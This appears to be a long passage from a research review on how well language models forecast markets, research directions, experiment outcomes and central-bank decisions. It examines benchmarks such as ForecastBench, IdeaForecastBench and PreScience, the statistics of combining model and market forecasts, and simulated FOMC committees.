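The most serious objection is that a system can answer market questions by repeating the market price. ForecastBench shows forecasters the price from about ten days before the deadline, and GPT-4.5 more or less repeated it. Bastani and colleagues found that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

Dominus calculated that a forecaster who always copied the market price would have had an index of 70.9 on market questions in August 2026. The Institute's test models typically scored 51.5 when they weren't given the price, barely better than always answering 50%. When they were given it, they typically scored 68.1, still less than if they had copied it exactly. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market.

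Copying can't fully explain the scores of Cassi and the superforecasters, because both were well above 70.9. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and one of them wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right". But Cassi's success depends partly on the market. When its forecast is far from the price, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it. In the version that Bastani and colleagues described in early 2026, this step improved the Brier score by almost 0.01, more than half of the remaining gap to the superforecasters.

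It isn't certain that either Cassi or the superforecasters really beat the market. Both do so convincingly when tested on their own, but no entry does after a correction for testing all 527 at once. Dominus considers the separate tests fair because other people had singled out both Cassi and the superforecasters before the reanalysis. I think that is right for the superforecasters, who were in the benchmark from the start as the human comparison. The argument is less persuasive for Cassi, because the Institute singled it out for its high rank on largely the same questions, and that rank may have been partly luck.

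Vaticinus Research (2026) reached a harsher conclusion in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, using 25 rounds of ForecastBench. It estimated that leading models added almost no information beyond the price in a busy market, and that two years of progress had not changed this. The superforecasters added more than ten times as much in their single round.

Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. An AI system did as well as the market, but it had taken much of its forecast from market prices. Before the September 2025 rate cut, superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, the market at a little over 90% and the AI system at just under 90%. Good Judgment treats this as a sign of superior human judgement. However, a 92% forecast of an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.006,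 barely worse than the perfect score of 0. It would take many such meetings, including some with surprise decisions, to show who was better.

### General skill and reading statements

A high rank on ForecastBench doesn't show that a system can interpret a president's speech. Many of the dataset questions have nothing to do with anyone's statements, and a system can do well on them with base rates and recent figures. On market questions, traders have already read the relevant speeches, so a system that uses the market price benefits from their interpretation. Adding news articles didn't help in the 2024 test by Karger and colleagues, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.122 with the market price and 0.127 with the price and news.

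General forecasting skill still matters when judging a threat, because the forecaster has to start from a sensible base rate and avoid overreacting. A system that does badly on ordinary questions will probably misjudge threats too.

The main actors also make many conditional statements. A central bank may say it will cut rates if unemployment rises, and a president may threaten arrests if a march goes ahead. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts told Alexander that the systems were improving but were probably still behind the best superforecasters. The Institute plans to use the strategy game *Freeciv* to study a related problem, whether systems can predict the effects of a decision. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one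 thing and see what happens, which they can't do with a real government.

The 2024 results suggest a similar weakness. Half of the models' questions were about pairs of events, such as whether both would happen. GPT-4o, the best model on these, scored 0.130. The superforecasters hadn't answered them, so Karger and colleagues multiplied the superforecasters' probabilities for the separate events, as if the events were unrelated. This crude method still did better than GPT-4o, scoring 0.076.

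Forecasting skill may not carry over to every subject either. Alexander notes that in summer 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. One surprise is weak evidence, but forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. This record is a reason for caution about using general forecasting systems to predict research.

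### How much a forecast adds

Someone who already has a market price needs to know whether to adjust it when a language model gives a different forecast, not whether the model is better than the market. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) show how to work this out.

Let g be the external forecast, f the model's forecast and o the outcome, which is 1 or 0. The disagreement is d = f − g, and the external forecast's error is e = g − o. Now move the external forecast part of the way towards the model's:

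combined forecast = g + w × d

With a weight w of 0 we keep the market's forecast, and with a weight of 1 we replace it with the model's. The error of the combined forecast is e + wd. If E[ ] stands for the average over many questions, its Brier score is

E[(e + wd)²] = E[e²] + 2w × E[de] + w² × E[d²]

The first term is the Brier score of the external forecast alone. The other two are the change that comes from using the model. Differentiating with respect to w and setting the result to zero gives the best weight:

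w = −E[de] ÷ E[d²]

Putting this weight back into the equation shows how far the Brier score falls:

gain = E[de]² ÷ E[d²]

Suppose E[de] = −0.004 and E[d²] = 0.04 on past questions. The best weight is then 0.004 ÷ 0.04 = 0.1. If the market's probability of a rate cut is 70% and the model's is 55%, the disagreement is −15 points and the combined forecast is 70 + 0.1 × (−15) = 68.5%.

This model is much less accurate than the market. Replacing the market's forecast with the model's (w = 1) would raise the Brier score by 0.04 − 0.008 = 0.032. If the market scores 0.075, the model scores 0.107, yet the best combination of the two scores 0.0746. A model is more accurate than the market only if its best weight is above one half, but it can improve the market's forecast if its best weight is anything other than zero.

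The important quantity is E[de], which is negative when the model tends to be below the market where the market is too high and above it where the market is too low. A model that copies the price has d = 0 and adds nothing. One that copies the price and adds random noise has an E[de] of about zero, so its best weight is also about zero. If E[de] is positive, the model tends to err in the same direction as the market but further, and the best forecast is the market price moved slightly away from the model's forecast.

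The gain in the example is only 0.0004. Detecting it would take roughly 6,000 independent questions by the sample-size formula used earlier, assuming the size of d is unrelated to the size of e. A forecaster with 50 resolved questions can't estimate a weight this small with any confidence.

A positive weight can also be misleading. An overconfident market might give a 90% chance to events that happen 80% of the time and a 10% chance to events that happen 20% of the time. A model that always forecasts 50% provides no information about any event, but the formula would give it a weight of 0.25, because moving the market's forecasts a quarter of the way towards 50% turns 90% into 80% and 10% into 20%. A fair test should therefore correct the market's systematic errors first and credit the model only with any further improvement.

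### The test on 4,974 questions

Tiwari and colleagues did this with 4,974 resolved yes-or-no questions. The external forecasts came from prediction markets, forecasting crowds and time-series models. Four open models, two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family and two from Meta's Llama family, answered each question without seeing the external forecast. The researchers went through the questions in date order and calculated the weights for each one only from questions that had already resolved. Each source of external forecasts had its own weights, and if a source had few resolved questions, the researchers moved them towards the average for all sources.

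After correction for its habitual errors, the external forecast had a Brier score of 0.0757. The best model alone scored 0.0946, which is 24.94% worse. The combination scored 0.0732, an improvement of 3.35% on the external forecast (margin of error 1.8% to 4.9%). A different correction for the external forecast would reduce the improvement to about 3.1%.

The improvement depended heavily on the source, as these six of the nine show:

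| Source of the external forecast | Questions | External forecast alone | Combined with the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, a prediction market | 1,904 | 0.0601 | 0.0597 |
| Manifold, a prediction market | 1,037 | 0.0731 | 0.0694 |
| INFER, a forecasting crowd | 601 | 0.0716 | 0.0668 |
| Time-series models of economic data | 214 | 0.1678 | 0.1600 |
| Time-series models of armed conflict | 72 | 0.1549 | 0.1491 |
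| Time-series models of financial data | 95 | 0.2418 | 0.2415 |

The improvements on Polymarket, armed conflict and financial data could be due to chance, because they are small or based on few questions. The Polymarket result fits Vaticinus Research's conclusion that models add almost nothing to the price in a busy market.

Tiwari and colleagues also ranked the market and crowd questions by how many people had taken part or how much they had traded. The models' combined weight averaged 0.20 in the quarter of questions with the least participation and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. If all four models forecast 55% and the market forecast was 70%, the combined forecast would be about 67% with the first weight and 69.6% with the second. A likely reason for the difference is that a large crowd has already taken into account most of the information a model has, though the data can't prove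 this.

The researchers then repeated the test after showing the models the external forecast. The models became more accurate, and their average Brier score fell from 0.102 to 0.098. But they also disagreed less with the external forecast, and the gain from combining it with theirs fell by about half, from 0.0015 to 0.0007. A model's forecast is therefore more useful as a second opinion if the model hasn't seen the first. ForecastBench's practice of supplying the price could have the same effect, raising a system's score while making its forecast less useful to people who already know the price.

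The study's main weakness is that its forecasts were hindcasts. Every question dated from at least 31 days after the model's training cutoff, which reduces leakage but can't rule it out. On a separate set of 1,173 questions from late February 2026 onwards, the improvement was similar, at 0.0023, but the margin of error included zero.

The models were also older and had no access to search. A system with search might add more, or it might find the market price and add less. Because these models read no news, speeches or minutes, their contribution came from what they had learned in training, not from anything an actor had recently said. To measure the value of an actor's words, researchers would have to combine the market price separately with the model's forecasts from before and after it read them, then compare the errors of the two combinations.

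## Research directions: forecasting from the published literature

There is rarely a market price or expert poll on what scientists will study next. Researchers who test language models on this question compare them with simple statistics or other researchers, or make no comparison. They also interpret the question differently, and each interpretation needs its own evidence. In robot learning, for example, a forecaster might predict that more people will work in the field, that someone will publish a certain idea, that this idea will beat a rival in an experiment, or that robots will pass a certain test by 2028.

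### Which topics will grow

The older way to forecast research needs no language model. Researchers list the concepts in a field and link two whenever a paper mentions both. A program learns from the network's history which kinds of unlinked pairs tend to become linked. Suppose no paper has combined diffusion models with flood prediction, but several papers combine each with satellite images. The program would rate that pair as more likely to become linked than two concepts with no neighbours in common. Mario Krenn and colleagues turned this task into a public test, Science4Cast, in 2023. In Impact4Cast, Xuemei Gu and Krenn used a network built from 21 million papers to predict how often other scientists would cite work on a new pair. A link shows only that a paper mentions two concepts, so these networks can identify a promising combination but can't describe an idea.

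Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *PreScience*, assembled 98,000 papers on artificial intelligence from October 2023 to September 2025 and set seven forecasting tasks. One is to predict how much each of 202 topics' share of all papers will change from the first year to the second. They score the forecasts with

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared differences from the average change)

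Forecasts are scored by R², which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for predicting the average change for every topic. Extending each topic's past trend in a straight line scored 0.15, and a method based on how widely other scientists cite the people working on a topic scored 0.17. Counting citations of the topic's own papers gave forecasts with the highest correlation with the real changes, 0.61, but an R² of −2.37. This method predicted fairly well which topics would gain, but its estimates of how much they would gain were very poor.

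None of these methods uses a language model, so they don't show whether reading the papers would improve on the straight line. A related task gives some indication. For each new paper, the forecaster ranks earlier papers by how often later work will build on both the earlier paper and the new one. A perfect ranking scores 1. Ranking the earlier papers by their similarity to the new paper's main references scored 0.30, and a GPT-5 agent that could search the literature and follow citations scored 0.29. A coding agent that spent up to 12 hours designing and testing ranking programs scored highest, at 0.38. On this task, a language model was more useful for writing a statistical method than for making the forecast itself.

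### Which ideas will appear

IdeaForecastBench, the benchmark by Li and colleagues from the opening examples, is the most direct test of whether models can forecast ideas. They sorted machine-learning papers into 52 topics and chose 12 monthly cutoffs, from July 2024 to June 2025, which makes 624 cases. In each case the model proposes five ideas. It can draw on an average of 590 papers from before the cutoff, and its ideas are checked against an average of 313 later ones. The main judge, GPT-4.1-mini, applies the matching rule described earlier, and each later paper can confirm only one idea.

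The hit rate is the share of cases in which at least one of the five ideas matches a later paper. Li and colleagues compared several ways of condensing the earlier papers, and this made a large difference to the hit rate:

| What the model reads | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 recent abstracts | 0.487 | 0.571 | 0.615 | 0.226 |
| Up to 20 earlier papers chosen for their relevance to recent work | 0.696 | 0.769 | 0.854 | 0.454 |
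| Eight points from older papers and up to 20 recent abstracts | 0.729 | 0.869 | 0.913 | 0.471 |
| A one-paragraph summary of up to 60 recent papers | 0.756 | 0.949 | 0.954 | 0.532 |

Every model did best with the summary, which covers three times as many papers as the 20 abstracts. The gain may therefore come from wider coverage, less detail, or both.

The hit rate is a generous measure because it counts a success if any of the model's five ideas matches a paper. Only 30% of GPT-4.1's ideas matched a paper when it read the summary. If each idea had an independent 30% chance of matching, at least one of the five would match 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵), so a hit rate of 75.6% is unsurprising.

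More surprisingly, the two Qwen2.5 models, which are small and no longer new, did much better than GPT-4.1. To investigate, Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini rate the breadth of 832 of the forecasts, without showing it any later papers. On a scale from 0 (narrowest) to 12 (broadest), GPT-4.1's forecasts from the summary averaged 3.6, while those of the two Qwen2.5 models averaged about 6.5. The narrowest group of forecasts matched a later paper 21% of the time, and the broadest group 41%.

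Li and colleagues can't tell how much of Qwen2.5's lead comes from the breadth of its ideas. When they required the highest specificity score for a match, the smaller Qwen2.5 model's lead over GPT-4.1 shrank only from 0.19 to 0.16. But that score measures how closely a paper carries out an idea, so a vague idea can still get the highest score. The ratings also left out Qwen3.5, so they can't show whether breadth explains why it did so badly. The models may also have seen some of the later papers in training, which is the leak discussed earlier.

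It is also unclear whether the judge is right about what counts as a match. In an earlier version of the experiment, eight people judged pairs of ideas and papers. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.135, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed so little that their verdicts can't tell us much about whether the model's verdicts are correct. Changing the judge also changes the scores. With Qwen3.5-9B as the judge, GPT-4.1's hit rate with the summary rose from 0.756 to 0.822. The hit rate of a forecaster that Li and colleagues had trained for the task fell from 0.545 to 0.296, partly because Qwen3.5-9B often failed to return a usable verdict.

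### Why a hit need not be foresight

Two invented forecasts about defending chatbots against jailbreaks show how much precision can vary. The vague one is that researchers will train models on more varied attacks. The precise one is that they will compare a model's internal activity at the start and end of each answer, and cut the answer off if the two differ by more than a set amount.

Suppose 313 papers on the topic follow, which is the average in IdeaForecastBench. Suppose also that someone who knows only what the field is already doing would expect 2% of those papers to match the vague idea and 0.02% to match the precise one. If the papers are independent, the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.98³¹³, or 99.8%, for the vague idea and 1 − 0.9998³¹³, or about 6%, for the precise one.

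The likelihood ratio introduced earlier measures how strongly a hit indicates foresight. Even with perfect foresight, the chance of a hit can't exceed 1, so a hit on the vague idea has a ratio of at most 1 ÷ 0.998, which is practically 1 and almost no evidence of foresight. A hit on the precise idea could have a ratio of up to about 16. IdeaForecastBench counts both as one hit, so forecasters can raise their scores by being vague.

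One remedy would be to check each idea against papers from just before the cutoff as well. An idea that matches those equally often describes what the field is already doing. Another remedy would be to require a probability for each idea and compare its Brier score with that of the base rate. A forecaster who gives the vague idea 99.8% would then score no better than the base rate. Li and colleagues measure how far each forecast is from the nearest earlier paper, but they point out that a vague idea can be far from every earlier paper, and a useful extension of existing work can be close to one.

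### The problem is easier to predict than the method

In another of the *PreScience* tasks, a model receives the few earlier papers that most influenced a real future paper, and has to write the future paper's title and abstract. A language model scores the result from 1 to 10. Copying one of the supplied papers at random scores 4.31, and a paraphrase of the real abstract scores 10. GPT-5, whose training data ended just before the test papers began, scored 5.64, or 5.86 as an agent that could search the earlier literature. The agent's score is a little over a quarter of the way from the copying score to 10. Real forecasts would also lack the large hint that the supplied papers give, because nobody can list a paper's main influences before the paper exists.

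Some of the agent's results were still striking. In one case, six of the supplied papers dealt with unanswerable questions and how models represent truth internally. The agent proposed looking for a direction in a model's internal activity that marks a question as unanswerable. The real paper did this, and the proposal scored 9. GPT-4o was given the same papers and proposed a general framework for handling questions with false assumptions, which scored 4.

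In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had agents write more than 90,000 research proposals without the hint. The agents worked from a library of papers published up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science. A language model broke each idea into parts, and a judge compared the proposals part by part with papers from January to August 2026. As a baseline, the researchers measured how often the 2026 papers matched one another. The table gives results for machine-learning systems, with agents that had an assigned topic and could read earlier proposals.

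| Share of 2026 papers matched by | Problem | Motivation | Approach | Research plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other 2026 papers | 28.3% | 42.6% | 4.0% | 7.2% |
| Proposals by Llama 4 Scout | 12.1% | 23.5% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| Proposals by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.0% | 2.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

An AI proposal can identify the problem a paper addresses without finding its method, as one of the 2026 papers illustrates. Some language models consist of many "experts", only a few of which work on any given word, and fetching an expert that isn't in memory is slow. The authors retrained the component that picks the experts to favour recently used ones. One AI proposal identified the same problem but suggested leaving the model unchanged and predicting from the user's topic which experts to fetch in advance. Another proposal from the same AI model suggested the retraining.

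Averaged over all areas and models, the proposals matched the 2026 papers 18% as well as those papers matched one another. That level of agreement between papers is too high a standard for a forecaster, because people writing in August 2026 could read what others had published in March. Writing up to 17 times as many proposals didn't close the gap.

Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most ideas, although expert reviewers gave its proposals the lowest ratings. Four newer models matched fewer, even though they might have seen some of the 2026 papers in training. As with Qwen2.5, vaguer proposals may have been easier to match.

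A proposal that matches nothing might be a good idea that nobody has tried. Zhong and colleagues tested this by having eleven experienced reviewers rate 192 documents, half AI proposals and half 2026 papers, without telling them which were which. Among the documents with no match, the proposals averaged 47 out of 100 for expected success and the papers averaged 72. Among those with a match, the gap was smaller, with the proposals at 54 and the papers at 69. This suggests the unmatched proposals were mostly weaker ideas. However, the reviewers recognised 86% of the proposals as AI-written and may have marked them down for it.

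Training can bring proposals closer to later papers. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to reconstruct proposals that could have led to papers from 2024, along with the reasoning behind each proposal. They then trained smaller models to imitate these examples, whereas the outcome-based training described earlier used scores on the models' own forecasts. To test a model, they retrieved the ten papers from 2025 most similar to its proposal, and a judge scored the proposal's resemblance to each. The proposal's final score was the highest of the ten, which again favours broad proposals. Training raised the average score for Qwen2.5-14B from 63.0 to 69.7.

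Most of that score depends on information that a forecaster wouldn't have, because the researchers gave the model a research question derived from the later paper. Before training, the model scored 62.6 with the question alone and 51.3 with only the earlier papers. In 60 comparisons between the trained model's proposals and proposals derived from published papers, experts preferred the model's 25 times, preferred the others 25 times, and called ten a tie. That is evidence that the model writes good plans for a given question, but only weak evidence that it can predict which questions people will ask.

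### Reading researchers' stated plans

Many papers end by saying what the authors think should come next. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, tested whether models would choose the same direction as a paper's authors. They took 19 machine-learning papers from December 2025 to February 2026 and removed the section on future work. They paired each of the authors' suggestions with a plausible one from a similar paper, making 80 pairs, and asked eight models which one the project should pursue.

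A model counted as agreeing with the authors only if it picked their suggestion in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. The models scored between 45.0% and 67.5%. They picked the other suggestion in both orders in 15.0% to 36.2% of pairs. Trehan and Chopra then asked the models to forecast which direction the researchers themselves would be more likely to choose. The models mostly made the same choices as before.

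The authors' suggestion was closer in wording to the rest of the paper in 64 of the 80 pairs, so a program that compared only wording would have been right 80% of the time, more often than any of the models. In a small trial, ten people chose the authors' suggestion 61% of the time, but they saw each pair in only one order, so their figure isn't comparable with the models'. The study also doesn't show what the authors did next. A suggestion at the end of a paper may be a real plan, a polite answer to a reviewer or an idea that the authors are happy to leave to others.

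### Which experiment will work

A forecast of an experiment's result can be scored without relying on a judge's reading of two abstracts. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two methods of jailbreaking a chatbot, and asked language models which had done better on most of the benchmarks in the paper. GPT-4.1 got about 51% of the 1,585 test pairs right. It got 77% after training on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs and with a search tool for related papers. In each test pair, at least one idea appeared after the model's training cutoff.

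The researchers counted an answer as wrong if the model picked a different idea when the order of the two was swapped. Guessing at random each time would score 25%, so the untrained model's 51% was well above chance. On 600 pairs, showing untrained GPT-4.1 the abstracts of related papers lowered its accuracy from 42% to 39%, while showing it summaries of the full papers raised it to 53%.

The comparison with people is much smaller. Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing (NLP) and had five of them judge each of 45 pairs. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). The seven-pair difference could be due to chance. Picking the best expert on each topic after the fact raises the human score to 60%.

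The system may also have learned what gets published. A paper that introduces a method usually reports that the method beats older ones, so a system could score well on published pairs by always picking the newer idea, which wouldn't help a laboratory choose between two new ideas. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy was about the same whether the newer or the older idea had won, which counts against this explanation. They also tested the system on unpublished projects from a set of 35 ideas that other researchers had carried out. Its accuracy there was 63.6%, which is a better guide than 77% to what a laboratory could expect, though the sample is small.

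*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) is a stricter, prospective test of newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Six models each read seven recent NLP papers. For each paper, the model designed five small experiments, set a threshold for each result and gave the probability that the result would pass it. Another agent then attempted all 415 experiments.

The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192, better than the 0.240 for a base rate taken from the other papers' experiments, so the models could predict results to some extent. But a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the descriptions of the five experiments did about as well, so the first copy's searching and reading of code had added nothing measurable. Averaging the forecasts of fresh copies of all six models improved the score to 0.179.

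The models were less successful at choosing which experiment to run. The auditors rated a model's top-ranked experiment highest in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. They rated the experiment the model had written down first highest about as often, so there is no sign that ranking helped. The auditors were also language models, and two of the three were among the models being tested.

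Kanke's results also show how much a forecast depends on the threshold. Four agents working from the same paper proposed to test whether a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. Reviewers thought all four results supported the hypothesis, but only three of the experiments passed. The agents behind those three had required a difference of 5 percentage points, while the fourth had required 8.

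Models are quickly getting better at a related skill, learning from one experiment what to try next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how much less computing power a model needs than a human expert to reach the same result. It estimates that this advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. This is a reason not to assume that results from 2024 models such as GPT-4o still hold, although *TasteVal* doesn't measure forecasting itself.

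### When a milestone will be reached

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CUSP, a test built from 4,760 scientific advances between January 2024 and March 2026 in eight disciplines, including biology, physics and artificial intelligence. For most advances, the model being tested must answer four questions: whether the advance will happen by a certain date, which of four methods will achieve it, how the model itself would achieve it, and when the result will appear.

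For advances made after its cutoff, GPT-5.4 picked the right method from four options 79% of the time. When it had to propose a method itself, it scored only 3.3 out of 10 for similarity to the real one. *IdeaTaste* found the same gap between recognising a good direction and producing one. GPT-5.4 correctly predicted whether an advance would happen 49% of the time, no better than chance.

That last figure is weaker evidence than it seems. GPT-5.4 did equally badly, at about 50%, on advances from before its cutoff, many of which it had probably read about, so part of the difficulty must lie in the questions. Wu and colleagues altered true claims to get questions with the answer "no". In one true claim, a new type of drug strengthened the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening the opioids' side effects on breathing and the heart. The altered question was whether a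 method would show the drug's chemical preference without strengthening pain relief. The original paper didn't report that, but another might have, so a model that answers "yes" isn't clearly wrong.

The models also predicted dates that were too late. GPT-5.4 put the drug result in November 2029, but it appeared in December 2025. The model's median error was 6.5 months. Part of the error comes from how Wu and colleagues chose the events. Suppose a forecaster at the start of 2025 correctly thinks that each of many advances is equally likely to come at any time in the next four years, and so gives a median date of the end of 2026 for each. A test built in March 2026 contains only the advances that came in the first 15 months. The forecaster's dates will be far too late for all of these, even though the forecast was right for the full set of advances.

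Questions asked in advance don't have this problem, and CUSP includes a few. One, from April 2026, asked when the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI agents operate a computer, would rise from 79.6% to 83%. That happened the next month, earlier than every model had predicted. This is a single question, but the result fits the wider record of forecasters underestimating AI progress.

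Wu and colleagues also compared people with GPT-4o on 100 advances in AI, giving both the same background material. People were right 73% of the time about whether an advance would happen, and GPT-4o was right 52.5% of the time. The people answered after many of the events had taken place. They were told to skip any they recognised, but half-remembered news may still have helped them. GPT-4o was also two years old by then, so the comparison is a poor guide to how people would do against current models.

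### What the published record leaves out

Most of these tests judge forecasts by later papers, so a forecast can count as a miss even when people did pursue the idea. A year-long project begun the day after the cutoff will finish too late for a three-month forecast window. Scientists often don't write up ideas that failed, and a company may keep a successful method secret. The scores are probably least reliable for commercially valuable methods, which companies have most reason to hide.

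The literature is also growing quickly. Most of the tests above use papers from arXiv, where researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post work before peer review. Monthly submissions to arXiv rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, partly because of AI tools, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Submissions in arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold over the same two years (Avasthi, 2026).

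The more papers are published, the more likely a forecast idea is to match at least one of them. If each paper has a 0.1% chance of matching an idea, the chance of at least one match is 26% with 300 papers and 45% with 600. A forecaster's hit rate could therefore rise from one year to the next without any improvement in the forecasts. Forecasting a topic's share of papers, as in *PreScience*, avoids this problem, but AI tools may distort the shares by speeding up writing more in some topics than in others.

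On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while the site improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Avasthi objects that the number of papers entering the record now depends on how much moderators can handle rather than how much science people are doing. So far the limit hasn't reduced the total, which Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) puts at 42,000 for October. One reason may be that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can take turns, as the blogger telescoper (2026) predicted large collaborations would do.

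A researcher who finishes three papers alone in November has to hold one back until December, which can move it from one test window to the next. Other rules affect which papers appear at all. Since autumn 2025, arXiv has accepted review articles and position papers in computer science only after outside peer review, which The Decoder describes as enforcement of an old rule. CERN Courier (2026) reported in July that authors who submit unchecked language model output risk a year's suspension. Anyone comparing forecasts from before and after these changes should score all the forecasters on the same months.

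A harder problem arises if researchers get their ideas from the same models that make the forecasts. Ajith and colleagues simulated a year of research in which GPT-5 wrote every paper and later papers could build on earlier ones. The simulated papers were less varied than real ones from the same period, and they became more alike over time. Kanke saw a similar convergence in real use. For one of the seven papers, which presented a faster way for a model to generate text, four leading models each made one attempt alone and one as a team. All eight attempts began with the same experiment, a check of the correctness argument in the paper's appendix. If a model predicted that someone would soon publish this check, it might well be right, because another copy of the model could have suggested the check to the authors.

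## Central banks: forecasting rates and growth from what policymakers say

Interest rates suit this kind of forecasting better than research directions do. A small committee sets them on dates announced in advance, and its members explain their reasons at length. Forecasters usually have only three outcomes to consider: a rise, a cut or no change. However, traders also follow these explanations closely, so a language model's forecasts have to compete with those implied by market prices.

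Most studies concern the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), the part of the Federal Reserve that sets American interest rates. It meets eight times a year. Nineteen people take part in the discussion and twelve of them vote.

### What the committee publishes, and when

| Text | What it contains | When it becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| Beige Book | What businesses and other contacts told the twelve regional Reserve Banks | Two weeks before the meeting |
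| Statement | The decision and a short explanation | At the end of the meeting |
| Projections | Participants' forecasts of growth, unemployment, inflation and interest rates | At the end of every second meeting |
| Press conference | The chairman's remarks and answers to reporters | After the statement |
| Minutes | A summary of the discussion, with views attributed to "several" or "most" participants | Three weeks later |
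| Transcripts | Everything that each person said | Five years later |

The Federal Reserve published the *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, September 15-16, 2026* (2026) on 7 October. Someone forecasting the committee's next decision could use them, but the transcript won't be released until the 2030s. A hindcast that predicts the next meeting from transcripts therefore relies on texts that no outsider had at the time.

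### Scoring a sentence for higher or lower rates

Economists call policymakers hawkish if they worry more about inflation and so tend to favour higher rates, and dovish if they worry more about unemployment and tend to favour lower rates. A model turns a text into an index by labelling each sentence as hawkish, dovish or neutral.

Kanganis and Keith (2025), in *OP-FED*, labelled 1,044 sentences from FOMC transcripts by hand to test how well models classify opinions on monetary policy. They labelled each sentence that expresses such an opinion by whether it implies the statement "We should tighten monetary policy", contradicts it or does neither. One participant said, "I would go with 'B' also." The speaker's position is unclear from that sentence alone, but the five sentences before it show that the speaker supported tighter policy, so the correct label is hawkish.

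An index can then average the sentences' scores, with 1 for hawkish, −1 for dovish and 0 for the rest. A passage of 40 sentences with six hawkish and two dovish would score (6 − 2) ÷ 40 = 0.1.

Kanganis and Keith estimate that speakers take a side in fewer than 8% of the sentences in the transcripts, and that about 65% of the sentences can't be labelled without the surrounding text. The best model they tested, Claude Opus 4.1, recognised opinions with 80% accuracy but got the speaker's position on monetary policy right only 61% of the time, compared with 89% for people. That model dates from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

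What a phrase means also depends on the state of the economy. Yao, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Fedspeak with Confidence*, give the example of a "strong" labour market, which may mean that no rate rise is coming soon in a weak economy but suggests that rates will go up in an overheated one. They trained a model to work through how an event would affect the economy, and what policy would follow, before choosing a label. Its average F1 across the three labels was 0.73 on minutes, speeches and press conferences from 1996 to 2022. GPT-4.1 scored 0.67 without special training, but did slightly better than the trained model on press conferences.

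These scores measure agreement with human labels, which are open to dispute. Kanganis and Keith object that the labels in Yao and colleagues' study count "U.S. inflation remains muted" as dovish, although the speaker hasn't recommended anything. Random labelling errors mostly cancel out over a long document, but systematic ones don't. A model that always treats "strong" as hawkish will produce a rising index in every recovery, whatever the committee intends.

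### Simulated committees

Some researchers simulate the committee instead of building an index, using the method described earlier for a single leader. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) gives GPT-4o five roles. An analyst works out the odds of a rate change from futures, contracts whose prices reflect where traders expect rates to go. An economist draws up three options. Three committee members, modelled on types of past participant, study economic data, the Beige Book and the latest projections, then debate the options and vote.

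Takano, Hirano and Nakagawa (2025), in *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs*, assigned seven copies of GPT-4o mini views ranging from strongly hawkish to strongly dovish. Each copy predicted the next rate decision using extracts from the Beige Book, recent inflation and unemployment figures, and the last two decisions. The copies then exchanged predictions and reasons, and could revise their predictions, for up to ten rounds.

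| | FedSight AI | Debate model |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings tested | All 16 in 2023 and 2024 | 60 selected from 2000 to 2025 |
| Correct predictions | 15 (93.75%) | 31 (52%) |
| Correct if the answer is always "no change" | 9 (56.25%) | 30 (50%) |
| Saw market prices | Yes | No |

FedSight AI got the direction right at all 16 meetings, and its one error was a quarter of a percentage point in the size of a change. With so few meetings, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 70% to almost 100%. A simpler version of the system got 14 meetings right, so the improvement that Hou and colleagues report is one more correct meeting.

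The result also doesn't show that the simulated debate helped, because the system starts with the market's odds, and Hou and colleagues didn't report how often the futures alone would have been right. The futures may have done just as well, because past chairs signalled their decisions clearly enough for markets to anticipate most of them, as Rugaber notes in *Warsh's gamble* (2026). Hou and colleagues compare their system with two statistical models on these meetings, but both did poorly. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, got the direction right at ten of the 16 meetings, one more than always predicting no change. A simple regression on the economic data got it right at five.

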